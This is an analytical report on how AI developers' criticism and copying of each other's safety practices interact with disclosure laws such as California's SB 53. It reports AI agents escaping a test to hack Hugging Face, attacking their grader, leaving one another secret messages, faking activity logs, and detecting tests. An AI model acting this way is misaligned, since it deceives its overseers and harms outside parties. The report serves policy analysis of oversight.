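Developers may criticize each other for reasons besides winning customers. Someone at Anthropic who belittles a rival's safety measure may believe the criticism and still be biased, because thinking better of the rival would weaken the case for their own work. An audience that checks only for commercial motives would miss this bias.

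The argument also undermines the idea of leading by example, because a company that has alienated its rivals is poorly placed to lead them, even if it sets a good example. Developers who agree to slow down will have to trust one another to respect the spirit of the agreement, since even embedded evaluators can't settle every ambiguity. Zarkesh says that Anthropic's dogmatic views of its competitors have already hampered cooperation.

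Zarkesh called OpenAI's disclosure "a true olive branch", because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would respond. Anthropic replied eight days later, and Kaplan both praised OpenAI and matched it, which is some evidence against the letter's pessimism. But Kaplan's article also fits Zarkesh's prediction that there would be reasonable arguments against almost any way of slowing down, and that Anthropic might struggle to separate them from its own interests. The letter is one former employee's account of attitudes inside Anthropic, and nobody has tested whether staff there judge OpenAI more harshly than the evidence warrants.

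### Other reasons for the same moves

Two companies can adopt the same safety practice because the same event alarmed them both. Over the summer, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the software that graded them. Amodei gave this incident as one of his two main reasons for slowing down, and said that every developer should act as if it had happened to them. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research.

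The incident also gave developers a reason to choose embedded evaluators in particular. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. OpenAI might have reached the same conclusion without Amodei's essay, since Altman said the company had been discussing the matter for weeks.

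OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken part, along with Google and Meta, in a trial assessment that METR ran in February and March (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). METR had also been working inside Anthropic for about a month when Altman replied to Amodei, so Amodei was promising to continue and extend work that his company had already begun.

Altman made his promise 17 days before the White House Accord was signed, so the Accord can't explain why he made it. But it may well explain why OpenAI carried out part of the promise. Mowshowitz notes that when OpenAI announced its four assessors, it presented them as meeting its commitments under the Accord and didn't mention what Altman had said in September. This let OpenAI measure itself against the weaker standard, since the Accord calls for an external auditor but not for one with an employee's access.

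Staff may also have pushed for these changes. Zarkesh and Coxon both left Anthropic with misgivings about the race to build more powerful AI, and a company that depends on people like them has a reason to reassure its remaining staff. But there is no direct evidence that staff pressure was the deciding factor in any of the changes.

Appealing to investors is a less convincing explanation. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares when Amodei wrote his essay, and Sharka has accused both companies of using talk of danger to support their valuations before going public. Outside scrutiny might reassure some investors, but a promise to develop products more slowly could easily deter others. The listing also doesn't explain why Anthropic published its loss curve in December, when its shares were already trading.

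The loss curves are the best evidence of copying because they have fewer competing explanations. No law or pledge required either company to publish the figures, and Kaplan said he was responding to OpenAI. But outsiders had also applied some pressure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called on Anthropic to follow suit and quoted METR's Ajeya Cotra hoping other companies would. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked OpenAI for sharing "More than Anthropic did!"

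### Copying compared with criticism

Copying was slightly faster than public criticism. Anthropic matched OpenAI's loss curve in 12 days, while xAI took 42 days to publish Grok 4's card and OpenAI took 65 to sign up its assessors. But the comparison unfairly favours copying, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already said that they wanted to slow down, whereas xAI had given no sign that it cared about model cards. Nobody knows whether a good example alone would have led xAI to publish sooner, but its rivals had been setting one for years, and publishing a card was already the custom when xAI released Grok 4 without one.

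Companies are also more willing to credit a good example than a complaint. Kaplan could thank Pachocki and look generous, whereas xAI could not have credited Barak and Marks without admitting that they were right. The public record therefore probably makes copying look more influential, relative to criticism, than it is.

A developer that reveals its training progress while its rivals reveal nothing gives them an advantage. Once a rival has published its own progress, the developer gives away less by doing the same, which lowers c, the cost of compliance in the earlier inequality. The rival's disclosure can also raise s, the share of the audience that acts, because people judge a company more harshly for withholding something that its closest competitor has disclosed.

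Bad practices can spread in the same way. Anthropic and the other three top-rated developers have all left themselves ways out of their promises to pause, so each can cite the others as a reason not to make a binding promise.

A developer that copies a rival's safety practice can also choose how much of it to copy. OpenAI's assessors might have had a different reception if Altman had never promised "the same". Because he had, Transluce could say that its access fell short of an employee's, and reporters could compare the programme with his promise. Whether OpenAI widens that access in 2027 will be a useful test of what such criticism can add to the influence of a rival's example.

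## How disclosure laws change the effect of criticism

Altman could promise "the same" access as Anthropic and then deliver less, because no law defined what an outside evaluator must see. Several laws now define other parts of the safety norms. California's took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union can already fine developers that break its rules. These laws give critics new facts and somewhere to complain. They also let a developer answer critics by saying it has obeyed the law.

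### The laws as of December 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model that takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The revenue of affiliated companies counts too, so xAI can't avoid these duties by being a small part of SpaceX.

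A large developer must publish a frontier safety policy and follow it. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a "transparency report", which can be part of a system card, summarising its tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

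Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that made New York's RAISE Act very similar to California's law, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide by the law firm DWT. But New York's regulator will have broad power to write detailed rules, which California's regulator lacks. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

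The EU's AI Act covers more companies but makes less information public:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who has the main safety duties? | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | The same | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
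| What must they publish? | A safety policy, and a report with each new model | The same | A summary of the training data |
| What must they tell the government? | Critical incidents within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | Critical incidents within 72 hours, and the same summaries | Serious incidents, and technical documents on request |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

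The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to test them, reduce the dangers and protect the weights. It doesn't require developers to publish a system card, so EU officials may learn much more about a model than its developer's rivals do.

California's law requires frontier developers with revenue below $500 million to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

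### The dispute over federal law

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026, when Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, examined California's rules. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full "recursive self-improvement" (AI taking over the work of improving AI), and measures to pace frontier development. The first three would give critics more information. The last two would restrict development directly, so their effect would depend much less on how people react to published documents.

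A federal law could also override the state laws. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The administration later called for overriding state laws that regulate AI development. DWT thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would also have overridden much state law.

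An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress or a court displaces it. But a developer that expects this to happen has less reason to build its testing around the law. If Congress replaced the state laws with a weaker federal law, a rival could still complain about a missing safety report but might no longer be able to call the omission illegal.

### New facts and a fixed deadline

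Under SB 53, a rival's researcher can compare a developer's safety policy with its latest transparency report. If the policy commits the developer to outside testing for biological-weapons risk and the report mentions no outside testers, the researcher has found a possible breach without an informant. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details, but they generally have to keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

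The law also requires a developer to publish the report before it releases the model or at the same time. xAI broke a custom when it published Grok 4's card six weeks late. The same delay today would be illegal for a large developer whose model is above the threshold.

However, much of the most revealing information goes only to officials. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public records law. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must report on incidents every year, but it will combine the information and leave out names. If the first report describes three incidents, a critic won't know whether they happened at three companies or one. Managers could see where their own company ranked in the US pollution inventory, but they won't be able to do so from an anonymous total.

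SB 53 also bars retaliation against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect employees who tell a journalist or a friend at a rival developer. An employee who wants this protection will therefore go to the government, and competitors may never hear of the problem.

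### A standard that each company writes for itself

SB 53 makes each company's own safety policy binding, so a developer that promises more takes on more legal risk. The policy must cover ten subjects, including how the developer secures its model weights and sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the law doesn't set those thresholds itself.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains why California trusts AI companies to design their own safeguards and disclose evidence about them. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could soon be out of date, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. Officials are supposed to verify what the companies say. The state still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the policies should be.

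A developer can also change its policy. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but sets no standard for the justification. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, and nothing in the law required it to keep that promise. Rivals can criticize a company's reasons for a change, but they can't report it for breaking a rule it has properly withdrawn.

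### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own policy, in what may be the first serious test of SB 53. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. As Nolan explains, OpenAI's policy required special safeguards for such models, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

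OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have this. OpenAI also called the wording of its policy "ambiguous", but Calvin of Encode AI, who had read the relevant documents, didn't think they were ambiguous. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

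Before 2026, the dispute would have been about whether OpenAI had kept a voluntary promise. SB 53 also made it a matter for California's attorney general. OpenAI replied within days, whereas xAI never replied to Barak and Marks's criticism. The law may have made a reply more urgent, but OpenAI also speaks to the press more readily than xAI does, so this one comparison can't show that the law had an effect.

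Only the attorney general can sue for a fine under SB 53, so neither The Midas Project nor a competitor could take OpenAI to court. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No fine is known to have followed. The EU's system is slightly more open, because a company that builds products on a developer's model can file a formal complaint with the authorities, though a company that only competes with the developer can't.

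The Midas Project doesn't sell AI models, so it wasn't trying to win customers from OpenAI. But it did have a history with the company. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed both Calvin and the group, which supported SB 53. A large rival could much more easily afford lawyers to handle a subpoena, but no rival is known to have joined the complaint.

### When a denial can be illegal

SB 53 bans companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. A large developer also can't mislead people about whether it follows its own policy. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

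Suppose a rival's researcher asks whether a developer tested its new model for biological-weapons risk. Under a disclosure law that penalizes false statements, a developer that falsely says yes risks a fine as well as embarrassment. An honest developer can reassure people more easily, because its audience knows that lying would be illegal.

An adviser to xAI claimed that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If a large developer made such a claim about a frontier model today, the attorney general could investigate it. But the ban does not require developers to answer questions on social media, so a cautious lawyer may advise against answering.

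The ban covers what developers say about their own models, so it does more to deter false replies to criticism than false criticism. A developer that makes false accusations about a rival's safety record doesn't break this part of SB 53, though the rival might be able to sue under the Lanham Act if the accusation appeared in advertising.

### Why the audience can matter more than the fine

The earlier inequality shows how a disclosure law with small fines could still work. In the made-up example, the developer would lose $500 million if the whole audience acted (H), gain $10 million from defiance (b) and spend $20 million on compliance (c). The chance of criticism (p) was 0.8. Suppose a twentieth of the audience acts (s = 0.05).

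Now add a fine, F, that follows every time someone criticises a breach. The expected loss becomes p × (s × H + F − b):

| Change | Calculation | Expected loss | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0.8 × (25 − 10) | 12 | No |
| Fine of 1 | 0.8 × (25 + 1 − 10) | 12.8 | No |
| Fine of 3 | 0.8 × (25 + 3 − 10) | 14.4 | No |
| Fine of 30 | 0.8 × (25 + 30 − 10) | 36 | Yes |
| No fine, but s rises to 0.08 | 0.8 × (40 − 10) | 24 | Yes |
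| No fine, and s falls to 0.03 | 0.8 × (15 − 10) | 4 | No |

In this example, a $1 million fine has little effect on the developer's decision, even on the generous assumption that the state always imposes it. Several violations at once would cost more, but the developer would comply only if it expected fines of over $10 million. If the law persuades another 3% of the audience to act, the developer complies even without a fine.

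There are good reasons to expect s to rise. People can read the developer's own documents instead of relying on a competitor's word, and a breach of the law is easier to understand than a breach of industry custom. A business customer's lawyers may also refuse to ignore a legal breach. But nobody has measured the effect, and the law could also do harm, as the last row shows. If the developer can point to a document that satisfies the law, some people may decide that the rival has no real grounds for complaint.

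New York originally planned fines large enough to matter in this example. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm summary, reports maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones before amendments cut both by 90%.

The EU's fines are much larger. 3% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone is about $500 million. Facing a possible fine of that size, the developer in the example would comply if it thought the chance of having to pay was above 2%.

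### The hack that fell outside the law

SB 53's incident reports gave critics no information about the most serious AI incident of summer 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, a senior official at California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as death or injury, and the hack caused nothing so serious. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic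 risk.

The hack arguably met parts of that definition. OpenAI had designed its test to measure the models' hacking skills in a sealed environment, not to get them to attack a real company. But when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it wasn't clear whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood Research later found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case that they were deceptive. The requirement to show a higher catastrophic risk was probably the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need a report to find out whether an incident meets these conditions.

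Even a compulsory report might have contained little more than the date and a short description. The public learned far more from OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside investigators, but OpenAI limited what the outside investigators could cover. They could examine only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. They also agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

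Arnold and Llerena note that employees of OpenAI and its competitors publicly asked many of the useful questions about the incident. Outsiders wanted to know, for example, how hard it had been to escape the test environment and how quickly OpenAI had noticed. A disclosure law could have required OpenAI to answer.

### Publishing the minimum

A legal minimum can become the most a developer is willing to publish. SB 53 "encourages" companies to match or exceed the industry's best practices but doesn't require them to. A developer that used to publish a 100-page system card could cut it to the summaries the law requires and still comply. Its rivals might criticise the change, but their criticism would again rest on industry custom rather than a legal duty.

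A badly written reporting duty can discourage testing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only the assessments it carries out, and the law sets no minimum for them, the company has a reason to make them less rigorous or skip them. SB 53 reduces this danger by requiring the company's policy to describe how it assesses risks from internal use, but the company chooses how demanding that policy is.

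Lawyers may also make companies less candid. Before SB 53, a researcher could write "we would never release a model with this weakness" and risk only embarrassment. Now, if that sentence appears in a safety policy, the company could be fined for breaking it. A lawyer will probably want "we will consider appropriate safeguards" instead. After the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, developers might make their policies less ambiguous, which would help critics, or more ambiguous, which would protect the developers. The law's exception for good-faith statements doesn't solve this, because a company that wrote its policy sincerely can still be fined for breaking it.

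Arnold and Llerena add that while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that disclose incidents will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. A narrow law leaves that problem in place for incidents outside its definition. Still, fear of scrutiny doesn't always prevent disclosure, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents after OpenAI did.

Disclosure has limits even when a developer is honest. Rost argues that it works well against ordinary trade secrets, but much less well when the AI system itself can distort the evidence. Recent models can detect some tests and change their behaviour. A law can force a developer to publish a test result, but readers may still not know how the model would behave when it doesn't detect a test.

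### "We comply with the law"

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". This reply is useful to an accused company because few people will read the law and the safety policy to check it. It also shifts the argument from whether the model was safe to whether the company broke a rule.

Politicians can use the same defence. When Mission Local asked about criticism of Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of an earlier, stricter safety bill, his office replied that he had signed SB 53. The reply didn't address the complaint that SB 53 had missed the hack.

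A developer's defence that it has complied with the law is strongest when nobody has checked. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If officials don't verify what developers publish, a rival's expert may be the only person who can show that a report meets the law's requirements but reveals little about the model's dangers.

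### Bills that companies can still change

A pending bill can make criticism more powerful. If a rival exposes a breach during the debate, legislators may respond with a tougher law, which raises H for every developer. Companies may also comply early to show that a law is unnecessary, or to avoid a rush when it takes effect. xAI and Meta both published new frameworks shortly before legal deadlines.

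But companies can also spend that time weakening the bill. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. SB 53, which replaced it the following year, had neither requirement. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 too after lobbying by the technology industry. New York enacted the RAISE Act, but with amendments that cut its fines by 90% and delayed enforcement until 2027.

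Developers disagreed about SB 53. Anthropic supported it, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face hack (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

A developer can put more pressure on its rivals by supporting a law than by criticising them, because the law binds every company it covers. OpenAI may have changed its position because it learned something from the hack. But it also badly needed to show at the time that it took safety seriously, and stricter rules would have imposed costs on its competitors as well.

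State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes the earlier one, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. Calvin also thinks it could have led to mandatory audits and other measures against such incidents. Both men had campaigned for SB 1047, and nobody can know how OpenAI would have prepared its test under a different law. But the bill's audits would at least have given outsiders access without OpenAI's permission.

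### Investigations under other laws

Officials have pursued developers under laws unrelated to system cards. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, names OpenAI and Altman as defendants. Its first numbered paragraph, which reads in full "Not so," follows an opening citation of OpenAI's own web page on parental controls.

After the Hugging Face hack, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The coalition's letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) cites news reports by Reuters and Tom's Hardware. Alabama, a member of the coalition, then issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also announced an investigation,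 even though state officials had said OpenAI didn't have to report the hack under SB 53.

This sequence is close to what a critic would hope for, in which the public learns of a failure, officials react, and the company has to hand over evidence. But Hugging Face and OpenAI revealed the hack themselves, and journalists added details. Rivals' employees asked questions, though there is no sign that those questions led the attorneys general to act.

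The Federal Trade Commission took a similar approach. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. According to Axios, the agency is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. It could use that power against a misleading safety claim about any model, regardless of how much computation was used to train it. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and force it to change the design of its models, which suggests that an investigation can hurt a developer much more than one of California's fines.

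The European Commission could soon provide a better test. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations' systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. If the Commission agrees, a developer's most powerful models could be exempt from the Act at the stage when outsiders know least about them.

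All these investigations followed problems that users, journalists or the companies themselves had made public. A rival with specialist knowledge could still help by telling investigators which documents to ask for.

### Models below the threshold

SB 53's definition of a frontier model may leave out many of the most capable models. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than the law's threshold of 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, which California also counts. One commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may still have exceeded the threshold.

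In a made-up example, a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Because the total is only 9 × 10^25, the result isn't a frontier model, and the developer can release it in California without a transparency report. Another 2 × 10^25 operations of training would raise the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and the law would apply, though the model may have been almost as dangerous before the additional training.

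The gap affects most of the law's benefits for critics. The transparency report, the duty to report incidents and the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk all concern frontier models. A company that has never trained or begun to train one has no duties under SB 53, however large its revenue. The protection for employees is slightly broader, because qualifying staff at a company that has trained at least one frontier model can also report serious dangers from its smaller models.

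Outsiders usually can't tell which side of the threshold a model falls on. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in October that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded it. But according to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said people have often overestimated how much computing power the company's models needed. A rival that relied on such an estimate could wrongly accuse a developer in public of breaking the law. The developer could then dismiss the whole complaint, even if the missing report did break an industry norm.

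The threshold will probably cover a smaller share of powerful models as training methods improve. If the number of operations needed to reach the same ability halves each year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 0.75 × 10^26 in two years and would no longer be covered, despite being just as capable.

The EU's lower threshold covers more models. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is below California's threshold but well above the EU's 10^25, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold as systemic risks. But the AI Act doesn't require developers to publish a system card, so rivals may still have little to criticise.

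California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition, and then review it every year. It has to consider whether people outside a company could verify which models the law covers. A rival's researcher could check a threshold based on revenue or published test scores more easily than one based on operations, although a company could try to keep its scores just below the threshold. The legislature would have to pass any change, and companies would again have time to lobby against it.
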